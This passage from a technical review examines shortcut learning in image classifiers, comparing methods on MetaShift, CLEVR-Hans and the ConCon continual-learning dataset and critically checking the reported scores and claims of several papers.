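| SAGE | none | 79.1% | 82.3% | 64.2%, 77.4% |
| DDB | validation | 81.2% | 81.3% | 67.0%, 73.9% |

DDB has the highest worst-group accuracy, but it also started from the highest baseline. SAGE gained the most over its own baseline, 14.9 points, followed by DDB with 14.2 and HSFM with 13.1. The two-point difference in worst-group accuracy between DDB and SAGE is about five dogs, and the standard error for 259 dogs is 2.5 points at this accuracy. SAGE claims the best worst-group accuracy in its MetaShift comparison, which leaves out DDB.

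SAGE also used 1,024 training images instead of 1,123: 202 cats on sofas, 348 cats on beds, 124 dogs with benches and 350 dogs with bikes. Its validation and test counts are the standard ones. Having 99 fewer training images probably makes the task slightly harder, if it matters at all.

### Better recognition or a different threshold?

HSFM raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points but average accuracy by less than two. Its final scores imply that it classified about 200 of the 259 dogs and 156 of the 201 cats correctly, which is about 34 more dogs and 26 fewer cats than its baseline. The mean of the two class accuracies rose only from 77.3% to 77.4%.

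Simply requiring stronger evidence before answering "cat" would have roughly the same effect. The adjustment is still useful because it removes most of the bias towards "cat" on shelf photographs, but there is little sign that the network became better at telling cats from dogs. Judged by the worst-group score alone, the improvement would look much larger.

DDB classified about 34 more of the 460 photographs correctly than its baseline, and SAGE about 23 more, so neither method merely gained accuracy on one animal by losing it on the other. Both retrain the feature extractor on new images, while HSFM can only reuse existing features. HSFM also depends on the network it starts from. Its gain on this test was only marginal with ViT-B/16, another common image network, and the paper attributes this to the small validation set.

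### Shelves in the validation set

The group-label column is misleading for this dataset. Every validation photograph shows a shelf, so the animal's label already identifies the group, and choosing hyperparameters by worst-group validation accuracy needs no extra annotation. The important difference between methods is whether they use the shelf photographs at all, since these show the setting that is supposed to stay hidden until the test.

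HSFM relies heavily on the validation photographs. It is set to use the 64 most difficult validation images of each animal, but there are only 34 cats and 47 dogs, so it must use the entire validation set. Last-layer retraining, which learns directly from these photographs, scored 72.8% in HSFM's comparison. DDB uses them to choose its settings, including how many photographs to edit and how heavily to weight the results. With only 34 cats, measured accuracy on cats has a standard error of about seven points if the true accuracy is 80%, so the choice of settings is partly luck.

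SAGE uses no validation photographs, so it is the closest of these three to a real test of an unseen setting, although its image generator and CLIP were presumably trained on plenty of pictures of shelves. Without a validation set, the number of synthetic images has to be chosen some other way, and choosing the number with the best test score would make the result look too good. In SAGE's experiments, retraining only the last layer of a standard network gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% with 44 synthetic images, 68.5% with 88 and 73.4% with 132, compared with 69.5% with 68 real shelf photographs.

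A fairer comparison would give every method the same 1,123 training images and no shelf photographs. Validation could use photographs of both animals against another unseen background, which would test whether the chosen settings work beyond one background.

### Photographs without a visible animal

Wrong labels are a more serious problem here than in a balanced training set because they teach the shortcut. If a photograph labelled "dog" shows only a bike, a network can reduce its loss on that image only by using the background or memorising the picture. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues tried to turn the dogs in 400 training photographs into cats, DDB discarded 299 of the edited pictures. They explain that in many of the original photographs the dog is very small or missing.

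*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing image features, excluded MetaShift after a manual check of the cat and dog photographs found some that lacked the labelled animal, the labelled object or both, including some with the shelf tag. Errors like these in the test set would limit the score of even a perfect classifier. They could account for some of the roughly 20% of photographs that DDB and SAGE still get wrong, but finding out how many would require checking the 460 test images.

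## CLEVR-Hans and confounders that never fail during training

Rendered scenes avoid the problem of a dog missing from a photograph's annotations, because the program that draws each scene records the objects in it. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, used such a program to make CLEVR-Hans, where the objects in a scene determine its class. For example, one class consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. In this class, the large cube is always grey in the training set and has other colours only in the test set. A network therefore never sees a training image on which the colour gives the wrong answer.

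### From CLEVR to CLEVR-Hans

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) created the scene generator for *CLEVR*, a test of programs that answer questions about pictures. They named *CLEVR* after Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

For each image, the generator randomly chooses three to ten objects, along with their attributes and positions. Each object is a small or large cube, sphere or cylinder, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours, which gives 96 combinations. The generator keeps the objects from intersecting, ensures each is at least partly visible, and shifts the camera and lights slightly at random. The 3D program Blender then renders the scene.

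Stammer and colleagues added rules for which objects must appear. The smaller of their two datasets, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

| Class | Rule | Training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | The large cube has a random colour |
| 2 | A small metal cube and a small sphere | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
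| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | No confounder | No change |

The other objects in a scene are random, except that they cannot make the scene satisfy another class's rule. For instance, a scene in class 2 can contain a large cube, but not both a large cube and a large cylinder. Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images.

Many of the test images still follow the training pattern. If the eight colours are equally common, an eighth of the large cubes in class 1 are still grey, and if the two materials are equally common, half of the small spheres in class 2 are still metal. Only about 1,030 of the 2,250 test images would then depart from that pattern. A classifier that recognised class 1 only when the large cube was grey, and class 2 only when the small sphere was metal, would score 12.5% on class 1, 50% on class 2 and 100% on class 3, averaging 54%.

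CLEVR-Hans7 keeps these three classes and adds four with more complicated rules:

- a small cyan object in front of two red objects, where the cyan object is always a cube in training;
- at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one;
- three spheres in the left half of the image, joined in a tenth of the scenes by three metal cylinders in the right half;
- three metal cylinders in the right half.

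Stammer and colleagues count four of the seven classes as confounded, but they describe a change between training and test for only three: the classes with the grey cube, the metal sphere and the cyan cube. The fourth is presumably the class with three spheres on the left, which has the same mixture of scenes in training and test.

### Two rules that fit every training image

The true rule for class 1 is "a large cube and a large cylinder". But "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" also separates class 1 from the other classes on all 9,000 training images. The validation images have the same confounders, so choosing a model by its validation accuracy doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rule after training is proportional to

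P(labels | images, rule) × P(rule).

Both rules predict the observed labels perfectly, so training doesn't change their relative probability. If a learner ends up with one rule rather than the other, the cause must be either a bias it had before training, such as one towards short rules or easily visible features, or information from outside the training set.

Stammer and colleagues defined this class as scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, whatever their colour. But a learner that considered how the images were collected would have good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the cube must be grey. In a random sample of scenes that fit the definition, each large cube would have a one in eight chance of being grey, so the chance that all 3,000 would be grey is 8⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

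A network could also fit the training images by learning to recognise classes 2 and 3 and answering "class 1" for everything else. If it had learned the true rules for those two classes, it would be right on every test image, so a high test score doesn't prove that a model has learned the rule for class 1.

### A confounder on the object itself

In Waterbirds, a person can mark the background as irrelevant because it occupies different pixels from the bird. In CLEVR-Hans, the same pixels show that an object is a cube and that it is grey, so covering the colour would also cover the cube.

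This matters for methods that correct a network through heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced its answer. Stammer and colleagues give an example with handwritten digits, where each number has its own colour in training but not at test. A simple network classified 100% of the training images and 23% of the test images correctly. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the heat map highlighted the zero, which is the part of the image a person would want the network to use. The heat map couldn't show that the mistake came from the zero's colour, which all the nines had shared in training.

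### Where the convolutional network failed

Stammer and colleagues first trained a standard convolutional image classifier, a shortened ResNet-34, from five random starting points and averaged the results. Its accuracy fell from 99.55% on the validation set to 70.34% on the test set for CLEVR-Hans3, and from 96.09% to 84.50% for CLEVR-Hans7.

Most of the drop in the original experiment must come from the confounders rather than from unusually difficult test images. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network, ResNet-18, on unconfounded versions of the two datasets. It scored 97.87% with three classes and 98.71% with seven.

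Confusion matrices, which count how often a network gives each answer for each true class, show that the main difficulty on CLEVR-Hans3 was the grey cube in class 1, while the metal sphere in class 2 caused little trouble. Accuracy fell by 29.2 percentage points. That is seven eighths of a third, the drop expected if the network had failed on every class 1 image whose cube was no longer grey and nothing else had changed. The exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that the network could rarely recognise class 1 unless the cube was grey.

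One possible reason that colour misled the network and material didn't is that colour is easier to detect. A large cube's colour covers many pixels, while small metal and rubber spheres differ mostly in their reflections, and the network's input images were only 128 by 128 pixels. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the network could hardly detect material at all. Another possible reason is that grey is a better clue. In the other classes, only about one large cube in eight is grey, but about half of the small spheres are metal. A grey large cube therefore multiplies the odds of class 1 by about eight, while a small metal sphere only doubles the odds of class 2.

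CLEVR-Hans7 looks much easier than CLEVR-Hans3 mostly because its average covers more classes. Errors in a single class can lower the score by up to a third when there are three classes, and by up to a seventh when there are seven. Summed over the classes, the drop from validation to test was 88 points on CLEVR-Hans3 and 81 on CLEVR-Hans7.

Some of the improvement is real, since accuracy on the classes that appear in both datasets was higher in CLEVR-Hans7. Stammer and colleagues suggest this is because the additional classes contain more scenes with a large grey cube but no large cylinder. Such scenes make grey a less reliable sign of class 1.

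### Classifying a table of objects

Stammer and colleagues also built a neuro-symbolic model, whose neural networks pass information to each other in a form people can read. The first network turns the picture into a table with one row per object and columns for shape, size, colour, material and position. The second classifies the picture from the table alone.

The table comes from a network called Slot Attention, which starts with ten random vectors, or slots. Each location in the image divides its attention among the slots, and slot i receives the share

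exp(k·qᵢ/√D) ÷ Σⱼ exp(k·qⱼ/√D),

where k is a vector describing the location, qᵢ is one computed from slot i, and D is the length of these vectors. The shares add up to one, so the slots compete for each location. Each slot then updates itself using the locations it has won. After three rounds, a slot typically represents one object, and a small network reads off its attributes. Stammer and colleagues trained this part in advance on the original CLEVR images, using the correct attributes as labels. It had therefore seen large cubes in every colour.

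The classifier is a Set Transformer, a network whose output doesn't depend on the order of its input rows. It learned the classes from the confounded training set.

This model scored 98.55% on the validation set of CLEVR-Hans3 and 81.71% on the test set. Its test score was 11 points higher than the convolutional network's, but it still relied on the confounder, classifying only 52.98% of the class 1 test images correctly. Since the overall score is the average of the three classes, its average on classes 2 and 3 was about 96%. Accuracy on class 3 cannot exceed 100%, so accuracy on class 2 was at least 92%, far above the 50% expected from a model that required a metal sphere.

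The metal sphere did little harm even when material had its own column in the table, so poor visibility can't fully explain the difference between colour and material. Grey's greater value as a clue would explain the difference for both models.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

To find out which entries in the table matter, Stammer and colleagues used a method called Integrated Gradients. It starts with a table of zeros, gradually scales it up to the real one, and adds up the effect of each entry on the score for a class:

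eⱼ = zⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂g(αz)/∂zⱼ dα.

Here z is the table, zⱼ is one of its entries, g is the class score and α runs from 0 to 1. A large value for "grey" in the cube's row means the colour contributed to the answer. Unlike a heat map, this explanation separates the cube's colour from its shape.

A person can then correct the explanation by marking each entry that should matter with a 1 and every other entry with a 0. The training loss gains the term

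λ Σ (Aⱼ − eⱼ)²,

where Aⱼ is the mark for entry j and λ sets the strength of the correction. The sum runs over all entries and training images. Stammer and colleagues corrected the convolutional network in the same way, with heat maps in place of eⱼ and outlines of the relevant objects in place of the marks.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
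|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.55% | 70.34% | 96.09% | 84.50% |
| With corrected heat maps | 99.69% | 70.77% | 96.08% | 89.26% |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.55% | 81.71% | 96.88% | 90.97% |
| With corrected explanations | 100.00% | 91.31% | 98.76% | 94.96% |

On CLEVR-Hans3, correcting the heat maps helped the network classify only about ten more of the 2,250 test images correctly. The corrected maps highlighted the relevant objects more clearly, but the network could still use the objects' colour. Correcting the neuro-symbolic model raised its accuracy by 9.6 points, well beyond the variation between runs.

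The same correction to heat maps gained almost five points on CLEVR-Hans7, so Stammer and colleagues' heading "Visual XIL fails on CLEVR-Hans" is too strong for that dataset (XIL is their abbreviation for learning from corrected explanations). The rules in CLEVR-Hans7 involve more objects and their positions, which may make it more useful to show the network which objects matter.

A program, rather than people, supplied the corrections for every training image, using the true class rules. The 91.31% therefore measures how well the model could learn a rule it was given. People might give incomplete or mistaken corrections.

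Even with perfect corrections, the model misclassified almost 9% of the test images. When Stammer and colleagues trained and corrected the Set Transformer on the true object tables instead of Slot Attention's, its test accuracy was nearly perfect. Mistakes in Slot Attention's tables probably made the correction less effective during training. They are less likely to have caused the test errors directly, because the corrected model classified every validation image correctly using tables from the same Slot Attention network.

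Stammer and colleagues tried a single instruction, "never use grey", which is easier to give than a correction for every image. It penalises the model whenever a grey entry affects its answer. The instruction removed most of the model's bias against class 1, raising accuracy on that class from 52.98% to 83.50%. But overall accuracy rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%, so the average for classes 2 and 3 must have fallen from about 96% to 83%.

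### Supplying the rule or searching for it

Someone who knows the true rules can use them more directly by writing them as logic programs. Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021) did this in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, applying the programs to the output of Slot Attention. For every pair of objects, the class 1 program multiplies the probabilities that one object is large, that it is a cube, that the other is large, and that it is a cylinder. It then combines the pairs with a smooth version of "or", so one matching pair is enough. Colour isn't in the rule, so it can't affect the answer.

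This system scored 98.18% on the CLEVR-Hans3 validation set and 98.40% on the test set. It had not learned its rules from the confounded images, so its accuracy did not drop. The validation score also confirms that the true rules fit those images, apart from a few perception errors.

On CLEVR-Hans7 it had the exact rules but scored 92.19%, less than the corrected neuro-symbolic model. Rules that involve position and counting leave more room for perception errors. The rules of two classes also overlap, since a scene with three spheres on the left and three metal cylinders on the right satisfies both.

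A preference for short rules can replace a person who knows the true rules. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) introduces NEUMANN, a system that starts with very general rules and adds conditions one at a time. It adds only a few at first, then allows more while checking validation accuracy. From the confounded images, it found all three true rules of CLEVR-Hans3. It kept "metal" for the small cube in class 2 but left out the confounders, "grey" for the large cube and "metal" for the small sphere.

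NEUMANN's test accuracy was 97.43%, and an earlier system with a similar search, αILP, scored 97.52%. These figures are averages over three yes-or-no tasks, one per class, so they aren't directly comparable with accuracy on the three-class task.

Preferring short rules works here because the designers made each confounder an extra condition on top of the true rule. If the true rule for class 1 had required a grey cube, the training images could have been the same, and NEUMANN would have left out a necessary condition.

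### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Recent models also rely on knowledge from outside the training set. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming and Multimodal Large Language Models* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen-7B, a small language model from 2023 that can also read images. When asked to classify the scenes directly, it classified 51.60% of the test images correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

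They then combined the language model with a logic program that searches for rules. The language model described five images at a time and suggested what form a rule might take, and the logic program looked for a rule of that form that fit the descriptions. They repeated this for 60 groups of images per class and kept the most common rule for each class. The language model then applied these rules to the test images, which raised accuracy to 81.85%. Qwen-7B is old, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

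de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, start from Slot Attention's table and classify a scene by comparing it with earlier cases. A default answer stands unless a matching case with a different label challenges it, and a more specific case can defeat that challenge. Their system, SAA-CBR, scored 75.59% on the validation set and 75.13% on the test set.

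They see the small gap as a sign that the system learned general rules. It may have, but it also misclassified a quarter of the images in both sets. When they retrained Stammer and colleagues' neuro-symbolic model, its accuracy fell by 16 points from validation to test but was still seven points higher than their system's on the test set. Their ResNet-18 scored only 59.02% on validation, so its test score of 48.71% is better evidence of poor training than of shortcuts.

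Turan and colleagues used a concept extractor, a network trained on the original CLEVR images to describe objects. They compared three classifiers that use its output: one linear, one non-linear and one that learns through a game. In the game, a helpful "prover" picks 12 concepts that support the right answer, while a hostile one picks 12 that might mislead the classifier. The classifier receives only the chosen concepts. It must answer correctly when the helpful prover chooses, and either answer correctly or decline to answer when the hostile one does.

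| Model | Source of the score | Outside knowledge | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Peng and colleagues | general training on text and images | 54.76% | 51.60% |
| SAA-CBR | de Olim Gaul and colleagues | object labels | 75.59% | 75.13% |
| Qwen-7B with rule search | Peng and colleagues | general training, logic program | 88.37% | 81.85% |
| Neuro-symbolic model, retrained | de Olim Gaul and colleagues | Slot Attention trained on CLEVR | 98.86% | 82.43% |
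| Linear classifier | Turan and colleagues | concepts learned from CLEVR | 95.65% | 90.54% |
| Prover game | Turan and colleagues | concepts learned from CLEVR | 99.44% | 94.21% |
| Non-linear classifier | Turan and colleagues | concepts learned from CLEVR | 98.70% | 95.04% |

The best results come from models whose perception was pretrained on CLEVR's unconfounded scenes. A preference for short rules helps little if the system can't reliably recognise objects such as cubes. The effect of pretraining is clearest for NEUMANN, which dropped from 97.43% to 68.15% in Peng and colleagues' comparison when its perception network wasn't pretrained.

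It is less clear why Turan and colleagues' classifiers did so much better than Stammer and colleagues' original model, which also used CLEVR. The way the concept extractor describes objects may make the classifiers less likely to rely on colour, or the data may differ. Turan and colleagues give 1% of their images as 105, which implies a total of about 10,500, but the original CLEVR-Hans3 has 9,000 training images.

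They also measured what happens when the training and validation sets include some clean images, in which the confounders no longer hold. These are the test accuracies on CLEVR-Hans3:

| Share of clean images | Linear classifier | Non-linear classifier | Prover game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.54% | 95.04% | 94.21% |
| 1% | 91.03% | 94.84% | 97.11% |
| 5% | 93.34% | 96.13% | 98.88% |
| 20% | 93.46% | 98.09% | 98.82% |

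According to the paper's text, the prover game had the best test accuracy in every setting, but the non-linear classifier was slightly better without clean images. The game did better once the training data included counterexamples. If the clean images were split evenly among the classes and colours, 105 of them would include only about 30 large cubes in class 1 that weren't grey. Those images are enough to rule out "large grey cube and large cylinder", and the game's accuracy rose by almost three points, while the non-linear classifier's didn't improve. With 5% clean images, the game scored 98.88%, almost the same as the 98.92% it reached after training without confounders.

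## ConCon and confounders that change from task to task

In CLEVR-Hans, the network has all its training images from the start, and the large cube in class 1 is grey in all of them. But data often arrive in batches, and each batch can have its own confounder. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biologist whose first husky photographs all show snow. A colleague then sends husky photographs without that link to snow, but with a watermark on each one. Snow and the watermark each work as a shortcut for only one batch, so a learner that used both batches together could reject both shortcuts. The paper's ConCon dataset uses rendered scenes to test whether networks can do this.

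### Training on one task after another

Continual learning means training a network on a sequence of tasks while trying to keep what it learned from the earlier ones. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task changes the weights that earlier tasks depended on, and accuracy on those tasks can collapse.

Many remedies use replay, which stores some old examples in a memory buffer and mixes them into later training. *LibContinual* (2025), which presents a software library for continual learning, notes that results depend on the buffer's size and quality, and that storing data takes memory and can create privacy risks. Cumulative training is the extreme case, where the buffer holds all the earlier data. Joint training uses the data of all tasks at once instead of in sequence.

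Remembering earlier tasks doesn't help if the network solved them with shortcuts. *Spurious Features in Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2023) describes "local" spurious features, which correlate well with the labels within one task. A network could keep perfect accuracy on every task by remembering one such feature for each.

### One true rule and three confounders

Every ConCon image shows four objects from the CLEVR generator. A scene is positive if it contains a sphere and a small cube, and negative otherwise. This rule is the same in all three tasks, but the confounder changes from a blue object to a metal object and then to a large object.

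ConCon has two versions, called "disjoint" and "strict". These are the rules for the confounders in each:

| Task | Disjoint, positive scenes | Disjoint, negative scenes | Strict, positive scenes | Strict, negative scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue object, nothing metal or large | Nothing blue, metal or large | Blue object | Nothing blue |
| 2 | Metal object, nothing blue or large | Nothing blue, metal or large | Metal object | Nothing metal |
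| 3 | Large object, nothing blue or metal | Nothing blue, metal or large | Large object | Nothing large |

In the disjoint version, a confounder appears only in the positive scenes of its own task. In the strict version, it can also appear in any scene of the other tasks. For example, metal objects, the confounder in another task, might appear in both positive and negative scenes from task 1.

Each task has 6,000 training, 1,500 validation and 1,500 test images, half of them positive. Another 9,000 images, split the same way, form the unconfounded set, in which only the true rule determines the label. With three tasks in each of the two versions, the total is 63,000 images.

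### Which rules fit all three tasks?

Let g mean that a scene satisfies the true rule, and let c₁, c₂ and c₃ mean that it contains a blue, a metal and a large object, respectively. Let r mean that the network answers "positive". In strict task 1, g and c₁ both hold in every positive scene and neither holds in any negative scene, so the network can classify every scene in the task correctly by using the true rule, the blue object or various mixtures of the two.

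Training on all three strict tasks narrows the choice. A rule that is always right must satisfy

g and (c₁ or c₂ or c₃) ⇒ r ⇒ g or (c₁ and c₂ and c₃).

It must output "positive" whenever the true rule holds and at least one confounder is present. It must output "negative" whenever the true rule fails and at least one confounder is absent. The rule "any confounder present" violates the second condition because a negative scene from task 1 can contain metal objects.

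Training on the strict tasks does not determine how a network will classify two kinds of scene: positive scenes with no confounder and negative scenes with all three. For example, a scene with a large blue metal cylinder and three small yellow rubber cubes has all three confounders, but it is negative because it has no sphere. No strict task contains a negative scene with all three, so a network could classify this one as positive without making a mistake in training.

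The disjoint version leaves much more freedom to rely on confounders. Each positive training scene has exactly one confounder and each negative scene has none, so a classifier can label every training image correctly by checking whether any confounder is present, without using spheres or cubes.

Busch and colleagues also work out when the true rule is the only one that fits strict data. Every scene must have at least one confounder, and no scene can have all of them. Two tasks would be enough if the link between confounder and label reversed between them, with blue objects only in the positive scenes of one task and only in the negative scenes of the other. ConCon's three confounders meet neither condition.

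Attribute-only accuracy also differs between the versions. It is 100% for disjoint data and for any single strict task. For the three strict tasks together, the best classifier given only which confounders are present predicts "positive" when a scene has both a metal object and a large object. It would be right on about 80% of the images if all other properties are random. Steinmann's survey classifies ConCon as a semi-perfect shortcut, which fits the disjoint version but not the three strict tasks together, where every confounder appears in both classes.

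### What four random objects usually contain

The share of scenes left undecided depends on how common the confounders are. An object has a one in eight chance of being blue, and a one in two chance each of being metal and of being large. For four objects drawn at random, this gives:

| The scene contains | Probability |
|---|---|
| A blue object | 1 − (7/8)⁴ = 41.4% |
| A metal object | 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 93.8% |
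| A large object | 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 93.8% |
| At least one confounder | 1 − (7/8 × 1/2 × 1/2)⁴ = 99.8% |
| All three confounders | 0.414 × 0.938 × 0.938 = 36.4% |

The real shares differ slightly because the generator rejects scenes with hidden objects and then adjusts the mix of positive and negative ones.

A model that relied on the disjoint shortcut would classify almost every unconfounded image as positive. It would be right on nearly all positive images and wrong on nearly all negative ones, for an accuracy of about 50%.

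In strict data, the worst rule that still fits every task would answer "positive" for every scene with all three confounders. About 37% of negative scenes have all three, and half of the unconfounded images are negative, so this rule would score about 81%. Any network that scores lower must also misclassify kinds of scene that were in its training data.

The same arithmetic shows that disjoint training has little in common with the unconfounded test. About 93% of random scenes contain at least two of the confounders, which never happens in disjoint training. The negative scenes in disjoint training contain only small rubber objects that aren't blue, and about one random scene in 400 looks like that. Busch and colleagues' claim that their design "ensures minimal distribution shift" between confounded and unconfounded images is therefore hard to accept for the disjoint version.

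### Eight ways to reduce forgetting

Busch and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and the neuro-symbolic model from CLEVR-Hans, which classifies a table of objects instead of the picture. They first trained both on unconfounded images to check that the models could learn the true rule. The ResNet scored 96.96% and the neuro-symbolic model 80.33%. The paper describes the object tables as perfectly accurate, but that is hard to reconcile with the 80.33%, because Stammer and colleagues' classifier was nearly perfect when it learned from true tables. Mistakes in recognising the objects probably limit the neuro-symbolic model.

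They then compared naive sequential training, which takes no precautions, with eight methods for reducing forgetting:

- EWC penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks.
- Experience replay (ER) mixes a random sample of old images into each new task.
- DER also stores the network's earlier outputs for those images and penalises departures from them.
- BGS stores equal numbers of images from each group.
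- FROMP stores images close to the earlier decision boundary and keeps the network's outputs on them stable.
- GDUMB stores a balanced sample and trains a new network on that sample alone whenever a task arrives.
- Progressive networks add a new subnetwork, with its own output layer, for each task.
- Generative replay trains an image generator and rehearses its pictures instead of stored ones.

The methods with a memory buffer could store 100 images, less than 1% of the 12,000 training images from the first two tasks. These are the ResNet's accuracies after the third task, averaged over five training runs:

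| Training | Disjoint, task 1 | Disjoint, unconfounded | Strict, task 1 | Strict, unconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential | 50.0% | 48.1% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| EWC | 50.1% | 47.7% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| ER | 100.0% | 50.1% | 54.6% | 51.0% |
| DER | 99.2% | 50.2% | 52.8% | 49.1% |
| BGS | 95.1% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| FROMP | 99.2% | 50.2% | 67.8% | 51.1% |
| GDUMB | 63.6% | 48.8% | 57.5% | 50.4% |
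| Progressive networks | 100.0% | 47.9% | 100.0% | 49.2% |
| Generative replay | 53.2% | 47.7% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| Cumulative | 100.0% | 49.9% | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| Joint | 100.0% | 50.0% | 98.2% | 95.7% |

### Remembering three shortcuts

On the disjoint version, five of the eight methods kept at least 95% accuracy on task 1, but all eight, as well as joint training, stayed near 50% on unconfounded images. The neuro-symbolic model did no better, scoring between 49.6% and 50.9% on those images.

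In an appendix, Busch and colleagues separate the errors on positive and negative images, and the results fit the "any confounder" rule well. After task 1, the networks correctly classified about half of the unconfounded images in each class. A rule based on blue objects would be right on about 41% of the positive images and 59% of the negative ones. After tasks 2 and 3, the networks called almost every unconfounded image positive, as the "any confounder" rule would.

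A network using the rule "metal object present" or "large object present" would also classify more than nine in ten images as positive, so this pattern alone doesn't identify the rule. But the networks trained with ER classified 99.6% to 100% of the confounded images correctly in all three tasks. Only the true rule or one that covers all three confounders would explain those scores, and the unconfounded result excludes the true rule.

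According to the appendix's heading for these results, models mostly fail on positive images, which is true of the confounded tests but not the unconfounded one. For example, a network that answers "positive" only for large objects misses every positive image from task 1, because none contains a large object. It classifies the negative images correctly, so its accuracy on task 1 is 50%, the same as that of naive sequential training.

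Joint training fails too, so the disjoint result isn't evidence of a problem specific to continual learning. Both rules fit the training images perfectly, and checking for one unusual object is probably easier than finding both a sphere and a small cube. Better memory of earlier tasks wouldn't help, because the images from those tasks also fit both rules.

### Contradictory shortcuts

On the strict version, ER's accuracy on task 1 fell from 100.0% to 54.6% with the same buffer size. This makes sense if the network learns shortcuts. In the disjoint version, it can add "or metal" to "blue" without contradicting anything, so a few stored images are enough to preserve the old answer. In the strict version, the shortcut for task 3 gives wrong answers on many images from task 1. The network then has to learn the true rule or memorise the stored images as exceptions, and memorising about 50 images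 per earlier task is easy.

BGS was designed to handle spurious correlations, but it did no better than ER. Within any one ConCon task, every positive scene has that task's confounder and every negative scene lacks it. Two of the four groups of label and confounder are therefore empty, so BGS can't balance them. Scenes that contradict the blue shortcut appear only in tasks 2 and 3.

Progressive networks show most clearly that remembering and generalising are different problems. They classified at least 99.8% of the strict confounded images correctly in every task, but only 49.2% of the unconfounded ones. Their separate output layers let them keep three contradictory shortcuts. However, they also needed a label for each image's task, and using it removes the conflict between shortcuts that might have led them to learn the true rule.

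*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) gives a related reason why preserving each task separately may not be enough. It uses two handwritten-digit tasks, one with noisy images, and a final test that combines what each task teaches. An ensemble that preserved all earlier knowledge did better than naive sequential training, but training incrementally on data from both tasks did better still. The paper attributes the remaining difference to "co-observation", where seeing both sets of data together helps a network learn features that serve both. In ConCon, seeing the tasks together also provides the counterexamples.

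The neuro-symbolic model benefited more from small buffers on the strict version. ER raised its unconfounded accuracy to 61.2%, from 49.8% with naive sequential training. A buffer of 100 object tables may be enough to reveal part of the true rule, whereas the ResNet must also learn to recognise a sphere from its 100 images. There are no results for buffers between 100 images and the full 12,000, so it is unclear how many would be enough for either model.

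### The claim of insidious confounding

After joint training on strict data, the ResNet scored 95.7% on unconfounded images, although each task on its own had a perfect shortcut. Negative scenes with all three confounders make up about 19% of the unconfounded set, and the training set had none. Even if all the ResNet's errors were on these scenes, it classified at least three quarters of them correctly. This suggests that it learned something close to the true rule instead of the worst rule that fits the training data.

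Cumulative training ended with the same 18,000 images but scored only 72.6%. Busch and colleagues call this insidious continual confounding, because the network fails only when the data arrive in sequence.

The ConCon paper explains that a continual learner usually keeps only the information it needed for its earlier decisions. If it solved task 1 by finding blue objects, it may have kept nothing about spheres and cubes. The later tasks then seem to contradict the earlier ones. This explanation is convincing for methods with little or no memory, but a model trained cumulatively still has access to every earlier image and could learn the true rule from them at any time.

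Busch and colleagues therefore added a "shuffled" run in the version published in 2025. They mixed the images of the three tasks, divided them into three parts, and trained cumulatively on those parts. The network still received its data in stages, but no stage had just one confounder.

| Training data | ResNet-18, unconfounded | Neuro-symbolic model, unconfounded |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded images | 96.96% | 80.33% |
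| Strict, joint | 95.7% | 70.8% |
| Strict, shuffled then cumulative | 89.5% | 70.1% |
| Strict, cumulative by task | 72.6% | 69.9% |

Training the ResNet in stages lowered its score by about 6 percentage points when the images were shuffled, and giving each stage its own confounder lowered it by another 17. The cumulative scores varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 5.8 points), but the 17-point difference is about five times its standard error.

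The neuro-symbolic model lost less than one point in total. Its joint score was about 10 points below its score after unconfounded training, so confounders affected it, but their order hardly mattered. Its score could have dropped much further, since chance is 50%. The claim that sequential training creates this kind of confounding therefore rests on one network, one order of tasks and one set of training settings.

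### Does the starting network explain the gap?

In the last stage of cumulative training, the network trains on the same images as in joint training. If the other settings match, the only difference is that it starts from weights trained on the first two tasks instead of random ones. Starting from trained weights is called warm starting, and it can lower accuracy even without confounders.

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it. With Adam, the optimiser that Busch and colleagues also used, this network reached 74.4% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on all the data from random weights. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the accuracies were 35.0% and 41.4%, and on photographs of house numbers there was almost no difference.

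In the CIFAR-10 demonstration, both networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, so the warm-started one had failed to generalise. Even a few epochs on the first half caused some of the damage. Stronger regularisation helped but didn't remove the gap.

Cumulative training on ConCon looks similar. The ResNet reached 99.68% accuracy on its training images but only 86% to 91% on test images from the same three tasks. Busch and colleagues attribute its unconfounded score of only 72.6% to this overfitting. Even the worst rule that fits the training data perfectly would score 81%, so reliance on such a rule can't be the whole explanation.

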